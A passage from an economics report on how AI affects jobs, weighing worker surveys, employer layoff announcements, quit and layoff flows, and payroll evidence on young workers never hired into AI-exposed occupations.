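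| Do you believe that AI or automation contributed to it? | Laid-off workers, ResumeGenius | 53% |

Gallup asked for the main reason, while ResumeGenius counted any contribution from AI, so a worker whose employer blamed both falling sales and a new chatbot could count as an AI case for ResumeGenius but not for Gallup. In the Gallup survey, 15% named restructuring as the main reason, and a restructuring can be a response to AI. ResumeGenius used an opt-in panel, and people with a grievance about AI may have been more likely to take part. In the same survey, the share citing AI more than doubled when the question changed from what employers had confirmed to what workers believed.

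The Resume Now figure is high partly because many people can know the same person who lost a job. If one worker in 200 lost a job to AI and each worker knew 45 others well enough to hear about it, about 20% would know at least one person who had. A question about acquaintances therefore gives little idea of how many people have lost jobs.

### What employers announce

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies publicly attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month, Lichtenberg reports. The count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that firms decided not to advertise, and teams that shrank as people left. American employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in September 2026. If that month was typical, layoffs publicly attributed to AI made up about 0.3% of the total.

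Workers' own accounts imply far more job losses from AI. Three per cent of 163 million is 4.9 million people, over 20 times Goldman's count for roughly the same period and about 7% of all layoffs and dismissals. Some of the gap is expected, because small firms rarely announce cuts and company layoff figures leave out freelancers who lose clients. But 4.9 million is also over 100,000 lost jobs a month, while Goldman's model put AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. The model subtracts jobs gained and the poll does not, which could explain part of the difference, but a gap that wide suggests that some workers blame AI for losses with other causes.

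Many of the monthly figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new work and tallies announced job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the tally records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what caused each cut. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. In November the share was back up to 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which comes to about 21,000 cuts.

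The swings, including the 30-fold drop between May and October, more likely reflect when a few large companies made announcements than changes in how useful AI tools were. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, writes that consumer products firms led November's cuts with 16,807, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. That month, Procter & Gamble said it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Jobs included in plans like that may not disappear for years.

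Jobs may disappear without layoffs. CME Group (2026) warns that the Challenger report of announced job cuts does not separate short-term from long-term cuts, or layoffs from attrition, and misses jobs eliminated in small batches. If a company announces 1,000 cuts and reaches its target by not replacing people who retire, the report counts 1,000 cuts although nobody was laid off. A firm that lets go of five people a month for three years may never appear in the report.

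### Why companies blame AI or avoid mentioning it

Critics accuse companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspects that some companies are presenting layoffs as good news, since investors react better to AI adoption than to admitting past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). The advocacy group TechEquity says in *AI & Jobs* that earnings calls and financial filings document this, often in the same quarter that executives blamed AI when talking to journalists. Even Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, told an interviewer that there was some AI washing and some real displacement (Fortune, 2026).

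Employers' official reasons for job cuts look doubtful when the figures for AI and tariffs are compared. Employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 job cuts in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, and economists found the gap hard to believe. Companies may have been reluctant to criticise government policy, while blaming AI carried little political risk.

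Another reason for doubt is that many companies announcing AI layoffs do not have tested AI systems ready to do the work, according to the research firm Forrester, quoted in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* Built In also describes a survey in which 60% of more than 1,000 executives said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of gains from AI, which may not arrive. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their company's headcount within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*.

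An employer that cut staff too early can still be telling the truth when it blames AI. If a company would have kept 200 people but for its managers' expectation that AI would replace them, then AI caused the cuts, even if the software later fails and the company hires again. Spending on AI can also lead to job cuts. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas has argued that money for some roles is going to AI whether or not AI can do the work. Someone who loses a job so that the company can buy more computing power has lost it because of AI, although AI has not taken over any of their tasks.

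Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about AI's role in job cuts. Quartz points out that blaming AI can damage the trust of the employees who remain. It cites a report by the consultancy Mercer that found the share of employees worried about losing their jobs to AI had risen from 28% in 2024 to 40%. Quartz contrasts firms that blame AI with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which cut 1,700 jobs in January while reporting strong results. ASML's finance chief said the aim was to remove layers of management and let engineers do their work. An outsider cannot tell from such a statement whether AI played no part or the company preferred not to mention it.

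Timing may also hide AI's role. Joseph Briggs, one of the Goldman economists, found that companies have historically delayed automation-related layoffs until downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a firm installs software in 2026 that makes 300 clerks unnecessary but keeps them until sales fall in 2028, it will probably blame the economy. It will be partly right, since the clerks would otherwise have stayed longer, but a tally of stated reasons would show no effect from AI in either year.

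The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that employment at firms adopting business AI tools grew by 10% over the next two years, mostly at those that spent the most per employee. This is evidence against the idea that adopting AI usually leads to immediate job cuts. It is weaker evidence that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing can more easily afford the tools.

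The announced figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated. They probably include some cuts that AI did not cause and leave out a larger number that it did, since most ways of reducing staff involve no announcement. But a company's honesty about AI hardly matters for deciding whether a worker was pushed out or drawn away, because a false reason for a layoff misleads people only about what caused the push. A designer laid off because her firm over-hired in 2021 was pushed out just as much as one laid off because a chatbot now does her work.

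### What workers know

Workers usually know whether their pay fell or their hours changed, whether they could have stayed and whether they had another offer when they left. They are much less likely to know why their employer acted as it did. Suppose a manufacturer starts using AI to translate its manuals and cancels its contract with an agency, which then stops sending work to a freelancer. The freelancer knows only that the work has stopped. She might blame AI because she has read about it, or think the agency was unhappy with her last job.

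Someone who expects AI to take their job will find it easy to blame AI when they lose it, even if the real cause was a lost contract. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Only about 3% of Dixon's respondents said they had lost a job to AI in three and a half years.

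Memory adds a further bias, because how a move turned out can affect the reasons workers recall for making it. For example, a call-centre worker might take a hotel job after her hours are cut from 38 a week to 24. A month later, she might say she could not live on 24 hours. Two years later, when she is running the front desk, she might say she had always wanted to work with people face to face. Both statements may be true, but only the first would lead a researcher to class her as pushed. A colleague who has been unhappy since leaving may have forgotten that he disliked the call centre and was already applying elsewhere.

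Pride can bias workers' answers in either direction, and the two biases may not cancel out. It is easier to say that AI took a job than that a manager thought someone else was better at it, and easier to say "I decided to leave" than "I was about to be laid off".

### Better questions

A better survey would ask about facts that workers know and leave the causes until later. The questions below are one way to do it.

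| Question | What the answer helps to establish |
|---|---|
| In the year before you left, did your pay, hours or security change? | Whether the old job got worse |
| Could you have kept the job on the terms you had a year earlier? | Whether the old terms were still available |
| When you decided to leave, did you already have another offer? | Whether a better job could have drawn you away |
| If the old job had not changed, would you have left when you did? | Whether the change at the origin was necessary |
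| If the new job had been no better than a year earlier, would you have taken it? | Whether the change at the destination was necessary |
| Who or what does your old work now? | Whether AI may have replaced you |
| What reason did your employer give, and do you believe it? | How the official and private accounts differ |

The fourth and fifth questions correspond to the two counterfactuals that define push and pull. People are not very good at predicting what they would have done, so these answers should be checked against their answers to the first three. If someone says they would have left anyway but had no offer, had not been looking for work and resigned a week after a pay cut, the pay cut probably mattered more than they say. The question about who does the work now should have specific options, including colleagues, a contractor, software, workers in another country, nobody and "don't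 know". The official American survey of displaced workers likewise records events such as a closed workplace or an abolished position, but not their causes.

The order of questions matters too. A respondent who has just answered ten questions about AI is likely to name it as a reason for leaving, so researchers should ask an open question about the reason before they mention AI. They could also measure the effect of prompting by randomly giving half the sample an open question and the other half a list of reasons. If 4% of the first half mention AI and 15% of the second half choose it, the list has added 11 percentage points. Some of those extra answers will be real cases that people had not thought to mention, so 4% may be too low.

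Interviewers should reach people within a few months of a move and interview them again a year or two later, when it is clearer how the move turned out. They should include people who are out of work and people who wanted to leave but could not afford to. They should also ask people who left out of fear when the worry began, and whether anything about the job had already changed by then.

A survey like this would need to be large. Dixon's poll found about 38 people who said they had lost a job to AI. If half of them said they were now worse off, the margin of error would be 16 percentage points either way. Cutting it to 5 points would take about 400 such people, and researchers would need to survey more than 13,000 workers to find them.

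## Quits, layoffs, unemployment and retirement among leavers

Nobody has run a survey of that size, but existing records show whether a worker quit or the employer ended the job, and whether the worker then started another job, looked for one or stopped looking. These facts are some evidence of why the worker left.

A worker drawn away by a better job has that job lined up before she gives notice, so her departure appears as a quit followed by a job-to-job move, with no unemployment in between. A worker whose employer cuts the position does not choose the date and often starts looking only after hearing the news, so that departure usually appears as a layoff followed by unemployment.

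### How much a route can prove

Many workers who are pushed out quit, and some who are drawn away take voluntary redundancy. In an invented example, 1,000 leavers were pushed out and 1,000 were drawn away. Employers laid off 60% of the first group, and a fifth of those laid off had a new job lined up. The other 40% quit, half of them with a new job lined up. In the second group, 95% quit and 5% took voluntary redundancy, and 90% of each had a new job lined up.

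| Route out | Pushed | Pulled | Share who were pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off, then unemployed | 480 | 5 | 99% |
| Laid off, then straight into a new job | 120 | 45 | 73% |
| Quit, then unemployed | 200 | 95 | 68% |
| Quit, then straight into a new job | 200 | 855 | 19% |

A layoff followed by unemployment is close to proof that a worker was pushed out. A quit followed by a new job is weaker evidence that a worker was drawn away, because about one in five people who leave this way were pushed. That share also depends on how many workers were pushed overall. If the occupation were in trouble and three times as many workers had been pushed, they would make up 600 of the 1,455 people who quit for a new job, or 41%.

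Routes are more useful for estimating the number of pushed workers in a group than for labelling individuals. If p is the share of pushed workers who take a certain route, q is the share of pulled workers who take it and r is its share among all leavers, then

**share of leavers who were pushed = (r − q) ÷ (p − q)**

In the example, p is 0.48 and q is 0.005 for a layoff followed by unemployment. If 300 of 1,000 leavers took that route, about 620 of the 1,000 were pushed, although employers laid off fewer than that. But p and q have to come from another source, such as interviews with a sample of leavers, and they can change when the labour market does.

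### Where the route misleads

Some people quit because they know a cut is coming. Suppose an insurer announces in March that it will close its claims office in September, and 40 of the 100 clerks find other jobs and resign by July. The insurer's records will show 40 quits, all followed directly by new jobs, but all 40 clerks left because the office was closing. The official survey of displaced workers includes such cases because it covers people who "lost or left" a job when the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *65.7 percent of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2024* (2024). JOLTS, the employer survey, counts the same clerks as quits. Neither survey would identify as displaced a clerk who sensed trouble and left before the insurer announced anything.

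Advance notice can also hide a push, because some workers find a new job before their last day and are never unemployed. American companies with 100 or more employees must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

Buyouts are hard to classify as quits or layoffs. In 2025 the US government offered federal employees the chance to resign and stay on the payroll for some months. Federal employment fell by 34,000 in January 2026 as people who had accepted left the payroll, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. Some of them had probably planned to retire that year anyway, while others may have accepted because they expected to lose their jobs without compensation. All of them resigned, and their paperwork would look much the same.

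Internal transfers may not appear in the figures on quits and layoffs. In its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* for December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts transfers to another location of the same firm as "other separations", along with retirement, death and disability. If an insurer moves 200 claims clerks to sales jobs in the same building, the occupation loses 200 people even though nobody has left the firm. The move could be a promotion or the only alternative to a layoff.

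Weak hiring is the most important exception at present. The bureau describes the quit rate as a measure of workers' willingness or ability to leave their jobs, and workers may be willing to leave but unable to. Suppose that in an occupation of 1,000 people, 100 a year would leave for a better job if they could find one, and employers lay off 50. In a normal year all 100 quit, so layoffs make up a third of departures. If hiring slows and only 50 of them find the job they want, layoffs rise to half of departures even though employers lay off no more people than before. Measuring quits and layoffs per 100 workers is therefore safer than measuring them as shares of departures.

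A low quit rate is poor evidence that workers are content. Goldman Sachs expects both hiring and layoffs in the United States to stay low for another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do, some workers whose pay or prospects have worsened will stay in their jobs because they have no other offers.

### Monthly flows by age

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, by Dominski, Boes and Lee, has the best available count of how workers enter and leave AI-exposed occupations. They revised it in November 2026 with data up to the middle of that year. The household survey interviews the same people several months in a row, so they could link each person's answers from one month to the next and count how many people entered and left each occupation, where entrants came from and where leavers went.

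They then compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 to see whether the flows had changed more in occupations where AI's abilities had grown more. Each figure in the table is the difference in that change associated with one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computer job. The figures are in people per month for every 100 workers in the occupation at the start. The column for leaving the labour force is the total who stopped working minus those who became unemployed.

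| Age | Entered from outside employment | Entered from another occupation | Left for unemployment | Left the labour force | Left for another occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −0.50 | +0.02 | +0.11 | −0.74 | +0.42 |
| 30 to 49 | +0.03 | +0.21 | −0.08 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| 50 to 64 | +0.30 | −0.55 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| All workers | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.17 | +0.04 |

None of the changes in the number leaving for unemployment or for another occupation is distinguishable from zero. For all workers together, the estimate for exits to unemployment is hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 0.1 per 100 workers a month, or a little over one in 100 a year. So the more exposed occupations had not had a large wave of layoffs by mid-2026, at least relative to the less exposed ones. The estimate for workers under 30 is much less precise and is consistent with a rise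 of about five in 100 a year.

The clearest change among young workers is that fewer entered from unemployment or from outside the labour force. The fall was about twice as large among those without a degree, at 1.04 per 100 a month. Payroll records also suggest that employers hired fewer young workers.

The number of young workers who became unemployed or left the labour force also fell, by 0.63 per 100 a month. This is not necessarily good news for them, because the measure divides leavers by the number of workers at the start. A group that has shrunk will have fewer leavers even if each person is just as likely to go. If five in 100 normally stopped working each month and the group shrank by 8%, about the fall these economists found, the count would drop by 0.4 per 100 without any change in behaviour.

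The last column matters most for identifying pull, because it would include workers drawn to better jobs in a different field, but it is also the least reliable. About 7% of people employed in two consecutive months have a different occupation code in the second month. At that rate, more than half the workforce would change occupation in a year, whereas Song and colleagues found that about a tenth of highly exposed workers did. Much of the apparent movement must therefore be noise, which arises when people describe the same job differently or clerks code the same description differently. Even among people who report the same employer in both months, 2% have a different code in the second.

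A second reason to expect this column to miss some of the pull is that interviewers return to the same address and do not follow people who move. A designer who relocates for a better job therefore drops out of the data.

Young graduates provide the most suggestive evidence of people being drawn away, but their movement between occupations probably began to rise before generative AI. The number who left exposed occupations for other occupations rose by 1.02 per 100 a month, with a wide margin of error. Dominski, Boes and Lee ran the same comparison on the years before ChatGPT and found a rise of 0.84.

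### Why unemployment can rise without more layoffs

Dominski, Boes and Lee did find that graduates' unemployment rate rose by 0.55 percentage points more for each standard deviation of exposure, in every age group. They found nothing similar in their comparison for earlier years. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in these occupations rose at the same time. They read this as churn, with employers hiring more graduates while more graduates lost or left their jobs.

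Longer searches could have the same effect. When the labour market is steady, the unemployment rate is approximately

**share of workers who become unemployed each month × average months they stay unemployed**

If 1% of workers become unemployed each month and take two and a half months to find work, the unemployment rate is about 2.5%. If they take three months, the rate is about 3%, even though no more people have lost jobs. The flow figures do not report graduates of all ages as a separate group, so they cannot show how much of the rise comes from more people losing work and how much from slower searches.

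More people entering unemployment from exposed jobs would suggest those jobs had got worse. Longer job searches suggest instead that the jobs workers could move to had got worse or become harder to get, which means a layoff does more harm to workers but does not cause one.

### Workers aged 55 and over

Younger workers rarely retire, and retirement is hard to interpret because people retire for many reasons. In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, Sanzenbacher (2026) looked for a change among older workers after ChatGPT's release.

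The household survey interviews people for four months, leaves them alone for eight, and then interviews them for another four. He used this schedule to check whether workers aged 55 or over were still working a year later. His data include about 102,000 pairs of interviews, with first interviews between 2014 and April 2025. He left out people whose second interview fell in the worst of the pandemic, and people whose first interview came before ChatGPT's release and second came after it.

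He gave each person's occupation an exposure score from 0 to 100 and estimated how the chance of stopping work varied with the score before and after the release. The estimates adjust for age, education, pay, part-time work, a spouse's retirement and several other characteristics. The table gives the difference in percentage points associated with 18 extra points of exposure (one standard deviation).

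| Situation a year later | Difference before ChatGPT | Change after ChatGPT | Is the change distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | −0.55 | +0.50 | Yes |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 | Yes |
| Out of the labour force | −0.54 | +0.28 | No |
| Retired | +0.11 | +0.02 | No |

Older workers in exposed jobs used to be less likely than others to stop working, probably because their jobs are less physical and better paid. After the release, that difference almost disappeared. Sanzenbacher's model predicts that the yearly chance of stopping work rises from 8.7% to 11.1% for computer programmers and from 9.9% to 12.1% for accountants. For painters, whose work AI hardly affects, it goes from 13.5% to 13.7%, which is still higher than for programmers.

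Press accounts have differed on whether these older workers were becoming unemployed or also choosing to leave. The Center for Retirement Research's online list of key findings mentions only a rise in job exits, which could mean either. The full results support a rise in unemployment but do not show a rise in retirement, for which the estimate is almost zero. The estimate for leaving the labour force in general is as large as the one for unemployment but much less precise, and is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.7 points.

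The accountant in the earlier example, who retires at 60 to avoid his firm's new AI tools, would be counted in the bottom row. There may be some people like him, but the margin of error rules out more than about four extra retirements a year per 1,000 older workers for each standard deviation increase in exposure.

Some unemployed people quit their jobs rather than being laid off. Sanzenbacher describes one way AI could end careers, in which workers who don't want to learn it quit and look for a job it won't affect. They count as unemployed while they look. The survey records whether unemployed people quit or lost their job, so a researcher could separate the two groups, but the published results don't. Among unemployed people nationally in October 2026, those who had lost a job or finished temporary work outnumbered those who had quit by about four to one, so most of the extra unemployment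 probably came from lost jobs.

The design cannot detect whether workers were drawn away by better jobs. Workers who moved to a better job count as still working, and so do those who were laid off in spring and had found a worse job by winter.

Sanzenbacher's result seems to conflict with the monthly flows, in which workers aged 50 to 64 were no more likely to leave exposed occupations for unemployment in 2026 than in 2023. The two results cover different periods, which explains at least part of the difference. Sanzenbacher's baseline is the years before ChatGPT, while the flow comparison starts in early 2023 and would miss any increase before then. In a second analysis by Dominski, Boes and Lee, which follows each occupation's exposure quarter by quarter, the unemployment rate of workers aged 50 to 64 rose by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of exposure. This agrees with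 Sanzenbacher, though their first method gave a smaller rise that could be chance.

Neither study establishes that AI was the cause. Technology companies began cutting staff in 2022, and Sanzenbacher notes that federal cuts to research funding may have hit exposed jobs especially hard. Whatever the cause, the older workers who lost their jobs were pushed out.

### After the layoff

In the three years to December 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the government's newest survey of displaced workers (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Worker Displacement*, 2026). That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey. Including people with shorter tenure, the total was 7.4 million, up from 6.3 million.

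The rise is less alarming than it looks because it is measured against a hiring boom, when employers had little reason to cut staff. The previous survey covered 2021 to 2023 and the current one covers 2023 to 2025, so the comparison is effectively between 2021–22 and 2024–25.

The total is also far below the 21.2 million layoffs and dismissals that employers reported in 2025 alone. Employers count every event, including dismissals for poor work, the end of seasonal jobs and second layoffs of the same person. The survey of displaced workers mostly leaves these out, so it is a much better measure of displacement. However, it relies on people's memories and appears only every two years.

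In January 2026, 66.1% of the long-tenured group had jobs again, almost the same share as two years earlier. But of those who lost full-time jobs and found full-time work, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey, Lichtenberg reports. These figures cover all occupations, so they show a weaker market for anyone who has lost a job, whether or not AI was involved.

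Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei used the same survey to compare people who lost AI-exposed jobs with other displaced workers, analysing more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who lost exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The jobs they found also tended to be exposed to AI.

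| Age | Extra time to return to full-time work, compared with other displaced workers |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | About 3 weeks |
| 35 and over | About 5 weeks |

The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before the new one, and was less likely to hold a second job alongside it. Mei called this encouraging, given the worry that AI would hurt recent graduates most. But the survey includes only people who had held a job, so it leaves out graduates who never got one.

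These estimates are early because people who lost a job in 2025 had had at most about a year to find another by the January 2026 interviews, and many had had only a few months. If the average search time covers only people who have found work, it leaves out the longest searches, and the true gap is probably more than a month.

A longer search does not always mean worse prospects, since exposed workers tend to be better paid and more of them can afford to wait. Their higher chance of unemployment after a year is harder to explain this way, because most people's savings and benefits would be running out by then.

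Goldman's study of four decades found that workers displaced by earlier technologies earned less in their next jobs. According to Fortune, this was mainly because they moved down to more routine work that needed fewer analytical and social skills, as the technology that removed their jobs had also made their skills less valuable. In an October analysis, Mei describes the delays for AI-exposed workers as similar in size to those in earlier waves, but says it is too early to assess differences by education or place.

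Like that earlier study, Mei's covers only people who were pushed out, so it cannot show how common pushes are. Because these people tend to return to exposed work, many of them also never left AI-exposed occupations as a group. When an accountant loses her job and becomes a payroll clerk, the number of accountants falls, but total employment in exposed occupations stays the same.

### Unemployment and career changes

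Some evidence suggests that workers are not being pushed out of exposed occupations in large numbers. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington, found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. Massenkoff and McCrory similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

Later data are less clear, and the result depends on how researchers measure the rise in unemployment. Dominski, Boes and Lee divided occupations into quarters by how much their exposure had grown. Between early 2023 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.8 percentage points in the most exposed quarter and 0.7 in the least exposed. But the most exposed quarter started at only 2.3% and the least exposed at 5.4%, so the rate rose by about a third of its starting level in the most exposed jobs and by about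 an eighth in the least exposed.

Unemployment could also stay low if workers who are pushed out immediately take worse jobs. Data on career changes could help to detect this. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports that 38.5% of people who changed jobs in 2025 also changed career, compared with 35% in 2019. Either push or pull could produce this rise, and it may not mean that more people are changing career, because the figure is a share of job changers. If the number of job changers had fallen by 10% since 2019, slightly fewer people would have changed career in 2025 than in 2019. When hiring is weak, people who would have moved to a better job in the same field stay in their jobs, so people who have to move make up a larger share of job changers.

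Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) reports that call-centre employment has fallen by 5.3% worldwide since its peak in December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Better hours may explain some of these moves, but they are unlikely to explain most of them in a shrinking industry. Resigning to go straight into another job usually suggests pull, so a researcher without pay records would probably count a call-centre worker who did this as drawn away, even if the new job paid less.

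## Young workers who are never hired

Pay comparisons, interviews and employment records all start with workers who left an occupation. When an occupation shrinks through a hiring freeze, the people who lose out are those employers would otherwise have hired. They have no earlier wage to compare with a later one, no record of a quit or layoff, and no reason for leaving. Researchers can only estimate how many of them there are.

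### Shrinking without layoffs

Suppose employers in an occupation hire 50 people a year at age 22, and everyone stays until they retire at 62. The occupation has 50 workers of each age, or 2,000 in all. Employers then halve their hiring to 25 a year and change nothing else.

| Age | At the start | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 26 to 29 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
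| 30 to 61 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| All workers | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Layoffs since the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four years, 200 people leave, all by retiring at the usual age, and interviewing them would not reveal a problem. Total employment falls by only 5%, but the number of workers under 26 halves. The shortfall spreads to older age groups as the smaller cohorts age, and after 40 years the occupation has 1,000 workers.

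Hiring rates can also hide the change. At the start, employers hire 50 people a year and have 200 workers under 26, a rate of 25%. When they halve hiring to 25 people a year, the rate drops to 12.5%. Four years later it is back at 25%, because the number of young workers has also halved. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. Hires of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped in the most AI-exposed industries after ChatGPT's release. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young workers.

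Researchers cannot interview the young workers who would otherwise have been hired either. Suppose 200 people apply each year, and employers reject 150 in a normal year but 175 after cutting hiring. Nobody can tell which 25 of the 175 would have got a job in a normal year.

### The generations that did not go into farming

Farming shrank partly in this way. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, measured how much of the decline came from farmers leaving and how much from new generations who never started. Their main sample covers men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries. For each country, they estimated

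**log(share of a birth cohort that farms in a given year) = year effect + cohort effect + error**

The year effect captures people of all ages leaving farming over time. The cohort effect captures the lower share of farmers among people born later, in any given year. The share of men in farming fell by an average of 2.1% a year. The year effect accounts for 0.9 points of that, and new cohorts account for the other 56% of the decline. Older farmers find it harder to change work, which can make generations look more different than they are. After allowing for this, new cohorts account for a little under 40% of the decline.

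Bart Hobijn, Todd Schoellman and Alberto Vindas Quesada estimate a higher share, probably in part because they did not adjust for age. Their chapter in Vindas Quesada (2019), *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, attributes 71% of the movement out of American farming between 1870 and 2010 to differences between cohorts, and 66% in an international sample. An earlier version, Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, found that half of the movement between sectors within cohorts had happened by age 30.

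Much of this was good for the young people, because schooling had given them better options. Porzio and colleagues found that a cohort with an extra year of schooling had about 10% fewer farmers than its country's trend implied. To check that schooling was the cause, they looked at 33 school reforms and 77 political events that might have changed how long children studied. For example, schooling stopped improving during Mozambique's war of independence. The children affected were more likely to farm as adults than the earlier trend implied, and the pattern reversed for those who went to school after independence.

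Porzio and colleagues argue that a fall in demand for farm workers should affect all generations similarly, so they treat a gap between cohorts as a sign that young people's skills have changed. Vindas Quesada and his co-authors explain the gap by the cost of retraining. Young people have decades to benefit from joining a growing industry, while an older farmer may never recover the cost of switching. In both accounts, young people choose to work elsewhere.

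This reasoning may not hold for office work. If a company that needs fewer staff keeps its current employees and stops hiring, the fall in demand affects almost only the youngest cohort. The same gap between generations could then mean either that young people had better options or that employers had stopped hiring them.

Even in farming, not everyone found other work. *Structural Change and Jobless Development*, by Ohnsorge, Rogerson and Xie, covers 48 mostly developing economies between 1990 and 2018. In the early stages of development, the share of the whole population with any job fell substantially as farming shrank. Porzio and colleagues would largely miss this because they studied only men, whose employment rates stayed high.

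### What the ADP payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of missing entrants in AI-exposed occupations. It uses ADP payroll records from a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorts occupations into fifths by the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths. It rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine the two figures into a shortfall:

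**1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19**

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%, and older workers had no comparable shortfall. The invented occupation shows much the same pattern after four years. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 turned 22 after ChatGPT came out, so the 19% figure mostly compares new entrants with those of a few years earlier.

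The hiring records fit this explanation. Young workers left their employers less often after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so the gap came from hiring rather than a rise in layoffs. Tucker also found that backfill hires, which replace people who have left, fell abruptly among young workers compared with older ones in the same industries.

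The 19% probably overstates how many jobs are missing, because someone who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one lowers one count and raises the other. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 50 who would have become customer-service agents become nursing aides instead. Exposed occupations now employ 950 young people, which is 5% fewer than before but 9.5% fewer than the 1,050 they would employ if they had kept pace with less exposed occupations.

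Brynjolfsson and colleagues also studied how people use AI in each occupation, using data on conversations with Claude. Anthropic sorts these into conversations where the AI does the task and those where it helps a person do it. Across occupations, one standard deviation more of the first kind of use was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The difference was about 4% for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. The second kind of use had no clear link with young people's employment and a small positive link with employment among workers over 40.

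This is their best evidence that AI is involved, since rising interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. It is not conclusive, because the data cover one company's chatbot, and occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI may differ in other ways, such as how easily a firm can move the work abroad.

Two of their own checks weaken the main result. In one, they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 percentage points to 9 and is only marginally distinguishable from chance. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, which would make education a rival explanation for the gap. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect of AI.

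The other check compares ADP's clients with the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. For professional services, information and finance, the gaps are similar in the two sources, at 23 and 21 points. ADP's sample leans towards large firms, so a graduate who is rejected by a bank and hired by a ten-person start-up may count as missing even though she has the kind of job she wanted. Tucker's government records, which do not depend on who uses ADP, support the direction of the result, with early-career employment falling by 12% in the most exposed industries over ten quarters.

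### Why the headline number changed

The headline figure has risen with each version of the ADP study, but part of the rise comes from a change of method.

| Version | Data to | Headline figure | Shortfall on the 2026 measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13%, adjusted for firm-level shocks | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16%, adjusted for firm-level shocks | Not reported |
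| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19%, unadjusted | 19% |

The 2025 figures, including the 16% in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), come from a regression that compares young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations within the same firm. An across-the-board hiring cut at a technology company therefore does not count as an effect of exposure. The 2026 figure is the simple ratio above, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer because it requires no modelling choices. Measured the same way at both dates, the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months.

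They had another reason to be cautious about the regression. For the 2026 version, they improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupations from workers' own histories. When they reran the August 2025 calculation on the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth fell from 11.7 log points to 5.3, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the next fifth changed little, from 10.5 log points to 12.8. The decline within firms is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2025, even though the unadjusted gap has widened.

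### Turned away or stayed away

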